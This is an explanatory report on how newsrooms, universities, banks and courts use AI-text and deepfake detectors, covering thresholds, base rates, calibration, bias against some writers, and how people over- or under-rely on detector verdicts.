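# How people and AI detection tools work together in organisations

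## What detection tools report and who acts on it

A detection tool, or detector, is software that scores how likely an item, such as a payment, a mammogram or a suitcase on an X-ray belt, is to be or contain what someone is looking for. In the past few years the term has come to mean mainly software for spotting text written by chatbots and deepfakes, which are images, video or speech that AI has generated or altered and that could pass for genuine. Newsrooms, universities, banks, police forces and courts have reasons to use this software.

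Detection software usually returns a result to a person, such as a journalist, lecturer, fraud analyst or detective, who decides what to do. An accurate detector therefore does not guarantee good decisions, since the person may ignore a correct result or believe a wrong one. Medicine and border control faced this problem earlier, when radiologists began to read mammograms alongside software that marks suspect areas and border officers began to compare faces with matching software. Researchers have had more time to measure how people and software work together in those fields. Tools for detecting AI-generated media are newer, the fakes change every few months, and there is less evidence on how people work with the tools.

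### From upload to result

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated phone call in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The next month, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS ran the call through an audio detector while testing free and low-cost tools. They described the test in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. The detector rated a downloaded copy of the file 74% likely to be fake, but it rated a recording they made of the call "highly likely real".

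Both files held the same words in the same voice, but their sound data differed. Developers train a detector on many examples that they have labelled genuine or synthetic, and the training picks out statistical patterns that separate the two groups. The software then measures how closely a new file resembles each group and returns a numerical score. Re-recording a clip lowers its quality and removes some of the detail the score depends on.

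The share of calls scoring 74% that are fake depends partly on how common fakes are among the calls people check, so it need not be 74 in 100. To act on the score, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item as needing attention. The tool flags the downloaded robocall at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. A flag on a genuine item is a false positive. A fake that passes without a flag, as the re-recorded call did, is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

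The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of tool. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, hand-picked for difficulty. It used AUC to measure how well each tool ranked the images. AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Hive, a commercial tool, had one of the best AUCs, at 0.90, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 24 of the 79 fakes, with no false positives. One free model flagged all 79 fakes, but also 19 of the 21 real images. Its accuracy was 81% and Hive's was 45%, though a program that called every image fake would have scored 79%. A hundred hand-picked images can't establish how accurate these tools are in the field, but they do show that a single accuracy figure is of little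 use on its own.

Tools also return results in different forms. Among the commercial services in that test, one gives a score from 0 to 100 and a category, and another gives a label and a confidence figure for each of several separate checks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram, a text detector, scores each segment of a document before it produces an overall confidence score and a label. Some image tools add a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that weighed most in the score. Others can return "inconclusive" or no result. The user cannot know from these results alone what the finding means for the item. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (CJR, 2025), by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, gives the example of a photograph that comes back as "30 percent artificial". The reporter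 still does not know which part was altered, or whether the alteration was more than a colour correction.

### Who has to decide

Newsrooms usually have to decide within hours whether to publish a clip, often while it is already spreading. The Tow Center guide describes a case at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, where in January 2024 a recording appeared to catch the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets reported that nobody had verified it, but reporters still interviewed parents, and the coverage added to the backlash. The principal received death threats. An employee with a grievance had made the recording with a voice-cloning tool. Editors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine recording as fake, which gives the person recorded an excuse to deny it. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe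 how public figures can exploit this "liar's dividend" to deny authentic evidence.

The same recording also went to the police, who need to know where it came from and be able to defend the answer. Baltimore's investigators called on two forensic experts and on FBI consultants, and the county held a news conference on the findings in late April, about three months after the clip appeared. A court has to decide how much weight to give a recording, and a mistake in either direction can affect someone's liberty.

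Newsrooms and courts can say that they don't know. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* that a wrong verdict is worse than none in both places, because it lends credibility to the wrong side. Their image tool therefore certifies a picture as authentic only if no known image generator can closely reproduce it, and otherwise abstains. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of generated images get a certificate. As a result, the tool abstains often. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 37% qualified when the researchers tested against a generator from 2022, and under 3% when they tested against generators from 2024.

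Universities check essays to decide whether to open a case against a student or, in admissions, whether to mark an applicant down. A news clip may have an original to trace, but an essay seldom does, so a student who is wrongly flagged may have no way to prove they did the work. Applicants usually submit several essays, which raises the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the share of applicants with at least one wrong flag was higher than the share of essays wrongly flagged.

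The bank has the least time to decide. When a customer or senior colleague calls to ask for an urgent transfer, an employee must release the money, hold it or end the call. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a case in which fraudsters impersonated people on a live video call and took tens of millions of dollars from a multinational firm. A false positive delays an honest customer, which does much less harm than wrongly accusing a student, so a bank can reasonably use a lower threshold. However, the bank's audio arrives over a phone line, where voice detectors work poorly.

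### How detectors do outside the laboratory

The WITNESS test was small and is now more than two years old. Besides the robocall, it included a viral fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which one tool caught in its original form but judged real after cropping and rescaling. It also included screenshots from AI-avatar videos, more than half of which were judged not AI-made. Larger tests have since measured how well the tools perform, confirming the weakness in images, video and sound but finding better results on text.

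*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the widest of these tests, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users, journalists and others flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Open-source detectors had AUCs close to 1 on their own test data, but on this material their AUCs fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left most of them near guessing. Commercial tools did much better, and the best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The set is harder than average because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. However, the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio, which inflates the audio result. The researchers estimated that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, based on how often their own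 labellers agreed with each other.

Published detectors do worse on video from newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on five-second clips of a single person speaking, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.90 on an older set of face manipulations. The detector that had led on the older set fell from 0.94 to 0.50. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, which explains part of the failure. The test included no commercial tools. Retraining the best detector on clips from one new generator raised its average from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on clips from another lowered the average to 0.72. Newer training data can therefore help, but nobody can yet predict which data will.

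Detectors are also less accurate on still images from newer generators. Hashmi and colleagues tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators and found that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), twelve detectors had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62 on modern AI images, and none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes when the threshold was set to allow a 5% false positive rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a regularly updated system, which classified 85.8% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images correctly, about level with the best commercial tool in the original study. But the system's developers ran that test themselves, on images that were by then two years old.

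Researchers usually report voice detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally frequent. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the top systems stayed below 2% on a standard test set, but no detector did better than 24% on one newer family of speech generators. Phone lines also make detection less accurate because they compress sound. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz found that a simple detector's error rose from 9.5% to 23.5% after telephone-style compression, though a bank's product may hold up better. Compression can also lead detectors to flag honest callers as fake. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), some detectors mislabelled more genuine speech after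 newer, AI-based compression. Nine of eleven free voice detectors scored between 48% and 63% on a recent independent leaderboard, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). That paper promotes a company that sells a competing product, but the figure fits what Chandra and colleagues found.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of why these errors recur. Each new device, compression format, recording environment or speech generator can be combined with all the existing ones, so the number of untested combinations grows faster than anyone can collect examples. The paper is about speech, but the errors in other media look similar. Chandra and colleagues found lower accuracy on videos where only some of the faces were fake, on audio with background music or in languages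 other than English, and on images with overlaid text.

Text detectors perform best. In a check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero sorted 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without error, although zero errors in 200 human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The admissions study had a better benchmark because it used essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed. Both tools had very low false positive rates on these essays when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. When the "mixed" label also counted and the confidence threshold was looser, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold, so those low rates don't apply to a university that treats "mixed" as suspicious.

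Pangram and GPTZero also sometimes label the same text differently. GPTZero matched Pangram's label on 88% of 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. Nearly all the mismatches were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. A low score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, too, because in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared once the text had been reworked.

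### How people do without a tool

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people rather than detectors tried to tell AI-made content from human work. Most results were near chance. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above 50%: all three for voice, three of seven for images, and two of 24 for text. The studies differed too much to pool, and many had few participants.

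The results for text are discouraging for universities, because experience seems to help little. Medical school admissions readers identified authorship correctly 56% of the time. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time. However, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme correctly identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements. Some people may have the skill, or some kinds of text may be easier to judge, but an organisation can't assume that its own staff can do it.

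People are best at judging voices, but they have begun to err towards suspicion. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners caught about 71% of fake clips, hardly changed from 2021, but their accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. At that rate, a call handler relying on ear alone would doubt more than one genuine caller in three. Video viewers err towards trust. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) gathered ten judgements on each of 96 videos and found that people rarely called an authentic video manipulated but missed many manipulations. Combining the ten judgements made the results more consistent but did not catch the fakes that most viewers had missed. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers, mostly technical students, recognised 76% of real clips and only 52.6% of fakes, though they saw muted five-second clips, which gave them less to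 go on than a journalist would have.

### Why the arrangement around the tool matters

The *DF26* results also show people and software going wrong on different items, which is the best reason to use them together. The students identified just 25% of the fakes from one generator, about the rate at which they called real videos fake, so they could not tell those clips from real footage. Three of the nine detectors did comparatively well on the same clips, with AUCs around 0.8. The students caught 77% of the fakes from another generator, while eight of the nine detectors ranked those fakes worse than chance would.

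Soprano and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged better when they saw a model's prediction, but note that a misleading prediction could pull them towards the wrong answer. Somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when a tool flags something. An operating model sets this out, along with the steps, roles, training, records and responsibilities around the tool. For the robocall, it would cover who receives the 74% and what else they check, such as where the file came from and whether it is a copy of a copy. It would also name the person who may decide to publish, and require a note of the reasons. Gazis and colleagues argue for managing the risk across the whole system, from publishing to incident response, and not through a flagging model alone. Berisha and colleagues reach much the same position from an engineering perspective. They would use detectors as auxiliary signals,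 one layer among several, and would not base a high-stakes decision on detection alone.

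## How to read a detector's score

A score of "92% AI" on a student's essay means different things depending on the detector. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the percentage as the share of the essay's continuous prose that the software judges likely to be AI-generated. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) also defines it as a share, so 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three suspect pages. Neither percentage is the chance that AI wrote the essay. GPTZero's score is closer to that, since GPTZero describes it as the model's confidence in the label for the whole text. GPTZero also points out that "100% AI" does not mean AI wrote every sentence.

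According to GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?*, a 90% result is correct 90% of the time "on similar documents". This holds for a lecturer's class only if the essays resemble GPTZero's test documents in style and length, and if the share written by AI is about the same. People tend to overlook that share, though it can change the probability that AI wrote an essay more than anything in the essay itself.

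### From a flag to a probability

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how much of the text it checks was written by AI. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 900 of the 990 flags (91%) are correct. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so 90 of the 189 flags (48%) are correct.

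The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value, and the share of all essays that AI wrote is the base rate. Written out, the sum is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table repeats the example with a false positive rate of 4%. It also shows the staff time needed to review the flags, assuming two hours for each one to read the essay, look at drafts and meet the student. A case that went to a formal hearing would take longer.

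| Share of essays that AI wrote | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 1,980 |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 378 |
| 10% | 4% | 900 | 360 | 71% | 2,520 |
| 1% | 4% | 90 | 396 | 19% | 972 |

In the last row, the university spends 972 hours, or almost 11 for each AI-written essay it finds. It spends 792 of those hours on students who did their own work.

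Nobody knows the exact base rate, but there are some figures to start from. Anh Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 12% of UK undergraduates in 2026 had put AI text straight into work they submitted, up from 3% in 2024. The survey counted students, not essays, so the share of essays containing such text is probably lower. The rate can be much higher in admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that 56% of the 2025 applicants to one American master's programme had submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, although the programme forbade it.

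The base rate has much less effect on how many honest students' papers the tool flags than on how many AI-written papers it flags. According to Do, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after working out that a 1% false positive rate on 75,000 papers a year meant about 750 wrongly flagged. That sum treats every paper as genuine, but if AI wrote 10% of them, the tool would still wrongly flag 675. Correct flags would rise from 675 if AI wrote 1% of the papers to 6,750 if it wrote 10%, again assuming a sensitivity of 90%. Vanderbilt's figure is therefore a fair estimate of how many honest students' papers the tool would flag, but a lecturer can't use it to judge how far to trust one flag.

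Odds make the arithmetic quicker and separate the tool's evidence from what was known beforehand. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is how many times as often the tool flags an AI-written essay as a genuine one. Here it is 90. The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If AI wrote one essay in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is the same 91% as before. If AI wrote one in a hundred, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. With a false positive rate of 4%, the likelihood ratio is only 22.5.

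The same method applies when the developer does mean "92% AI" as a probability. Suppose the developer calibrated the scores on a collection that was half human and half AI, as test sets often are. The prior odds in that collection were even, so a score of 92% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 92 to 8, or 11.5. In a class where AI wrote one essay in ten, that score means a 56% chance that the essay is AI-written. Where AI wrote one in a hundred, it means about 10%. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that scores calibrated on such a collection need not be calibrated in a classroom. He adds that no score can justify certainty as long as a person could have written the same words, however unlikely that is.

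### Setting the threshold

A threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a university thinks a false accusation is twenty times as bad as a missed AI essay. If the chance that AI wrote an essay is p, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − p) from accusing the student and p from letting the essay go. These are equal when p is 20/21, so the university should accuse only when p is above about 95%. For a bank, missing a fraud is the worse mistake. If holding an honest payment for a check is a fiftieth as bad as losing the money, the bank should hold any payment with more than about a 2% chance of being fraudulent.

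Few universities could say how many missed AI-written essays would be as bad as one false accusation. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a simpler rule, which they call a policy cap. The institution decides the highest false positive rate it will accept, sets each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compares how much AI text each one catches. Of the tools they tested, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Even with a cap, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of essays that are AI-written. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and one AI-written essay in a hundred, about 65% of flags would be right.

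Detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of AI texts at the same false positive rate. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, ran 16 detectors, one of them their own, on 5,000 texts. MAGE and Pangram-EditLens both had an AUC of 0.91. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, MAGE caught 4% of the AI texts and Pangram-EditLens caught 58%. At that threshold, a flag from MAGE would have a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is weak grounds for calling a student to a meeting.

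Moving the threshold a little may barely change how many texts a detector flags. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* includes a test on 336 research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, in which Pangram flagged 15.8% at a threshold of 0.4 and 14.9% at 0.6. Only about 1% of the abstracts scored between the two thresholds. When a tool gives nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1, a score of 98% is ordinary among flagged items and doesn't mean the case is especially clear.

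Weighing the harm of each error also shows why it helps to have an inconclusive band between "clear" and "act". Suppose a missed essay does as much harm as losing 20 hours of staff time, a false accusation does as much as losing 400, and an inquiry that settles the matter takes 2. If p is the probability that the essay was AI-written, letting it go loses 20 × p hours on average, so an inquiry is better once p passes 10%. Accusing the student without an inquiry loses 400 × (1 − p) hours on average, which is less than 2 only when p is above 99.5%. Every flag in the table above falls between those limits, so under these assumptions each would lead to an inquiry and none directly to a penalty. Real inquiries sometimes reach the wrong answer, which narrows the band, but only a very poor inquiry would close it.

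Vendors have built versions of this band into their products. Turnitin found more false positives among scores below 20%, so its report now shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19% and highlights no text. This lets some partly AI-written essays through, a trade-off that Turnitin's vice-president for AI accepts in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. GPTZero tells users to treat its "uncertain" result as no clear signal either way.

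### When two detectors agree

A lecturer who doubts a flag may well try another detector. If the two tools make their mistakes independently, agreement between them is very strong evidence. Suppose AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, and the first tool flagged 90 AI-written essays and 99 genuine ones. A second tool with the same accuracy would flag 81 of the 90 but only about one of the 99, so 99% of the double flags would be right. But suppose both tools react to the same feature of the prose, and the second still flags 81 of the 90 but also flags half of the 99. Then only 62% of the double flags would be right.

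Some detectors make the same mistakes. Schnell revisits a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 genuine essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the tools flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most, but they all flagged 18.

Other detectors may have less in common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on web pages that predate the AI models in the study, so most of the flags should be false. Flag rates varied by type of page, and the pattern differed between the two detectors. That suggests they react to different features of a text, though it does not show how often both wrongly flag the same page.

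Detectors that share a design are more likely to err together. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an image-checking system that combines five scores, three of them from versions of a single detector. Two versions with the same architecture were the least diverse pair in the system. All three versions also share a processing step that fails on images of unusual shape, so they abstain on exactly the same images. It helps to find out whether tools share a design before counting their agreement as confirmation.

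### Calibration, and how it gets lost

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often items are actually AI-made, so that AI made about 90 of every 100 items scored at 90%. A detector can rank items well without being calibrated. In the test described earlier, Hive ranked images well, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would have trusted most of the fakes. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) argues that calibration matters because moderators and verification teams act on the size of the score, while research on deepfake detection overwhelmingly reports AUC and detection rates.

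Calibration can fail because the base rate has changed or because the material has. A lecturer can correct for a new base rate with the odds calculation above, but no calculation can correct for new material, because the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate are no longer the ones the developer measured. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, had an AUC of 0.99 in the paper that introduced it. Creo and Ranganath collected three later tests by other teams, which found AUCs of 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. Creo and Ranganath suggest several possible reasons for the lower results, including harder test sets, better text generators and selective reporting in the original work.

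*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors are much less accurate on short answers, which contain too little language to judge, and that most struggle with essays that a person and an AI wrote together. Turnitin does not score files with fewer than 300 words of prose.

An organisation can measure a detector's false positive rate on its own documents by running it on work received before ChatGPT came out. Turnitin did this in 2023 with 800,000 older pieces of writing and put its rate below 1% for documents it scored above 20%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). In the admissions study, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The archive has to be large, because even finding no false positives in 300 old essays is consistent with a true rate of 1%.

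Text from before AI writing tools can't be used to measure how much AI text a detector catches, and writing habits change. In the test on research abstracts, neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram then flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts. The researchers warn universities to expect higher flag rates outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts in the older sample, so it probably has no general tendency to flag human-written theology. More theologians may be using AI, or their style may have become more like AI prose, and the flag rates can't distinguish between the two.

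### False positives that fall on one group

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. Liang's 2023 experiment raised this concern about second-language writers, because seven detectors were far less accurate on their essays than on essays by American pupils. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does careful writing with a limited vocabulary. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

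Evidence from current commercial tools is more reassuring. The admissions study found no difference in false positive rates for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, though overall rates below 1% left little room for a difference. The study covered only one programme, with essays of 250 to 500 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a Turnitin report that the gap between native and non-native writers in its own tool was significant only in texts under 300 words. Schnell also cites a study of detectors built for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native writers.

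*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 off-the-shelf research detectors on 135,389 manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company, and on the versions that native-speaking editors returned. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but cut MAGE's from 17% to 8%, so a university couldn't apply one correction for second-language writing across tools. The study included no native-speaking authors and no commercial detectors, so it can't show how large the gap between native and non-native authors is today.

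There is less evidence on autistic writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes as anecdotal the earlier reports that people and detectors mistake their writing style for AI. In the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, a lawyer who represents accused students said that many autistic students were being targeted, but lawyers see only the students who need legal help.

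Where false positive rates differ between groups, a flag is weaker evidence against a student in the group with the higher rate. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in both groups, and the false positive rate is 1% for native speakers and 4% for second-language writers, 91% of flags on native speakers are correct, compared with 71% of flags on second-language writers. Base rates can differ too. In the 2025 admissions round, 69% of international applicants had at least one flagged essay, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Using those figures as base rates would make each flag on an international applicant look more reliable, but would also mean suspecting people because of where they come from. A university can avoid that by using one base rate for everybody and still checking the false positive rate separately for each group.

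### Showing the result to staff

Staff can see the same flag in several forms. The table uses the second case from the worked example, where AI wrote 1% of the essays and the false positive rate is 1%.

| Format | What staff would see | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "92% AI" | Staff can't tell whether it is a share of the text or a degree of confidence |
| Verbal band | "Highly confident" | People attach different odds to the words, and the developer's test mix sets the error rate behind them |
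| Error rate at the threshold | "Wrongly flags 1 in 100 genuine essays" | Staff may take it as a 1% chance that this student is innocent |
| Natural frequency | "Of 189 essays flagged, about 90 are AI-written" | The counts are only as good as the estimate of the base rate |

Even experts can easily misread an error rate. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Chechitelli, then Turnitin's chief product officer, said the company's detector wrongly highlights human-written sentences at a rate of around 4%. She explained this as a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence might be human-written. But in an essay that a student wrote alone, every highlighted sentence is human-written, whatever the detector's error rate.

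GPTZero's bands are better defined than most because each has an error rate: under 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident" and 14% or more for "uncertain". But many readers would take "uncertain" to mean an error rate near 50%, which is far above 14%. The error rates were also measured on GPTZero's own test documents, not on the lecturer's students' work.

Natural frequencies have the best support. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people solve base-rate problems more often when they see counts of cases than when they see percentages. Most of that work used written problems, many of them about medical tests, so it is only indirect evidence for using the format with detectors. Creo and Ranganath instead show the reader which passages look AI-written and why. Their explanations won 72% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, but that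 doesn't show that they help a lecturer reach the right decision.

A count can also express uncertainty about the base rate. A university that doesn't know whether AI wrote 1% or 10% of its essays can show staff on screen that between 48 and 91 of every 100 flagged essays are AI-written.

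## What people do when a tool gives them a verdict

A lecturer who knows that only half of a detector's flags are right still has to decide whether to accept each one. Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, as when the lecturer accuses an honest student because the software flagged the essay. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right, as when a detector flags a fake clip and an editor publishes it anyway because it looks fine.

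Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. It is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to stop looking for other evidence once the output arrives. It can lead someone to act on a wrong flag, or to accept a fake because the tool didn't flag it. The second mistake is harder to discover because nothing prompts anyone to check again.

How often people agree with a tool doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. Someone who accepts 80% of a tool's verdicts relies on it too little if all the verdicts are right, and far too much if half are wrong. Researchers therefore need to know exactly which verdicts are wrong, and the easiest way is to make up the verdicts themselves.

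### Flags and all-clears

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, asked 390 people in the United States to judge whether pictures of faces were real or synthetic. Each person judged 32 faces with the help of a detector described as having a false positive rate of 3%, and 32 with the help of one described as having a rate of 30%. Both detectors were fictitious, and half of each one's verdicts were wrong. Before starting, half of the participants read two accounts of how criminals and bullies could use deepfakes, which were meant to make the risk feel greater.

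| What participants read first | False positive rate in the description | Followed "synthetic" verdicts | Followed "real" verdicts | Effect of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| Nothing | 30% | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
| Accounts of deepfake harms | 3% | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
| Accounts of deepfake harms | 30% | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more often participants called a face real after a "real" verdict than after a "synthetic" one. The verdicts changed people's answers, though each verdict was as likely to mislead them as to help. Participants followed "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones in every row. The study had no group that judged the faces unaided, so part of that difference may come from a general habit of assuming photographs are genuine.

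Among participants who read nothing first, the verdict changed answers by about the same amount under either description. The 30% figure mainly made them more likely to call any face real. They did so 54% of the time with the 3% detector and just over 60% of the time with the 30% detector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may have expected a detector with many false positives to miss few fakes, and so believed its "real" verdicts more. That reasoning would be sound for one detector at two thresholds, but it is unsafe for two different detectors, and the researchers gave participants no sensitivity figure.

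Participants who had read about the harms, unlike the others, followed more "synthetic" verdicts from the 30% detector than from the 3% one. The researchers interpret this as a preference for caution when the danger feels greater. But these participants rated the risk of deepfakes no higher than the others did at the end of the experiment, so the explanation is only a guess.

The instructions also misdescribed the false positive rate. They defined a 30% rate as 30 real photographs among every 100 that the detector calls fake, but that is the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on the base rate. They even described the 30% detector as one that "rarely misclassifies real images as fake" when it makes mistakes. Some participants may not have realised that they were using the worse tool, so the study is better evidence that verdicts influence people than of how people respond to a known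 error rate.

Participants rated their trust in the 3% detector at 3.75 on a seven-point scale and in the 30% detector at 3.62, compared with 5.34 for other people in general. How much they trusted a detector did not predict how often they followed it, so an organisation that asks its staff whether they trust a tool may learn little about how they use it.

People may also take the absence of a warning as proof that an item is genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect, after finding that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A reader who sees warnings on some items may assume that someone has checked all of them and that the rest passed. Zhou and colleagues see the same effect in their results, but their participants saw the word "real" beside each face that the detector cleared, and people may treat that label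 differently from the absence of a warning.

An item may have no flag because its score fell just below the threshold, because the tool did not score a file that was too short, or because nobody ran the check. Even when the tool has checked an item properly, the lack of a flag can be weak evidence that the item is genuine. In the test of 36 image detectors described earlier, Hive left 76 of the 100 images unflagged, and 55 of those, nearly three-quarters, were fake. However, fakes were far more common in that test than they are in most newsrooms.

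### Why people resist an accusation

Flagging an essay as AI-written amounts to accusing its writer, and people seem reluctant to accuse. The closest controlled evidence comes from lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people each judged ten short written statements about experiences such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half the statements were lies. Beside each one, participants saw a verdict from a made-up lie detector on a slider from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), and they answered on the same kind of slider. The researchers told some participants that the tool was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and they made its verdicts right that often.

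Participants placed their answers an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the tool did when it classified a statement as a lie, and about 5 points further from "true" when it classified a statement as true. Their answers were also further from the tool's position when its accusations were more confident, which the paper's title describes as a rejection of confident accusations.

The data also fit a simpler explanation. Suppose a participant thinks a statement is probably true, at +15, and always answers halfway between their own view and the tool's. If the tool's verdict is −5, the answer is +5, 10 points from the tool. If the verdict is −45, the answer is −15, 30 points away. The participant gave the tool the same weight both times, but the measured disagreement tripled. People who lean towards believing others would therefore seem to reject confident accusations even if they had no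 dislike of confidence. The experiment can't rule this out, because participants saw the verdict before giving their own judgement.

People are likely to lean towards believing others. Loconte and colleagues explain the result with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. They add that a false accusation has harmful social consequences, and that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. Even participants whose tool was 89% accurate tended to rate their own performance slightly above the tool's, and those who rated themselves higher departed further from its verdicts.

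Participants who saw the accurate tool's verdicts did worse than the tool alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. They must have changed the ranking of the statements, because pulling every score towards the middle by the same proportion would have left the AUC unchanged. With the weak tool, participants reached 0.57 and the tool alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

The overall result is more robust than the finer detail. The researchers excluded 120 people, nearly a quarter of those they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included these people in the analysis, they no longer found that the tool's accuracy changed the pattern of resistance to confident verdicts. The study also had no group working without a tool, so it can't measure how much the accurate tool helped.

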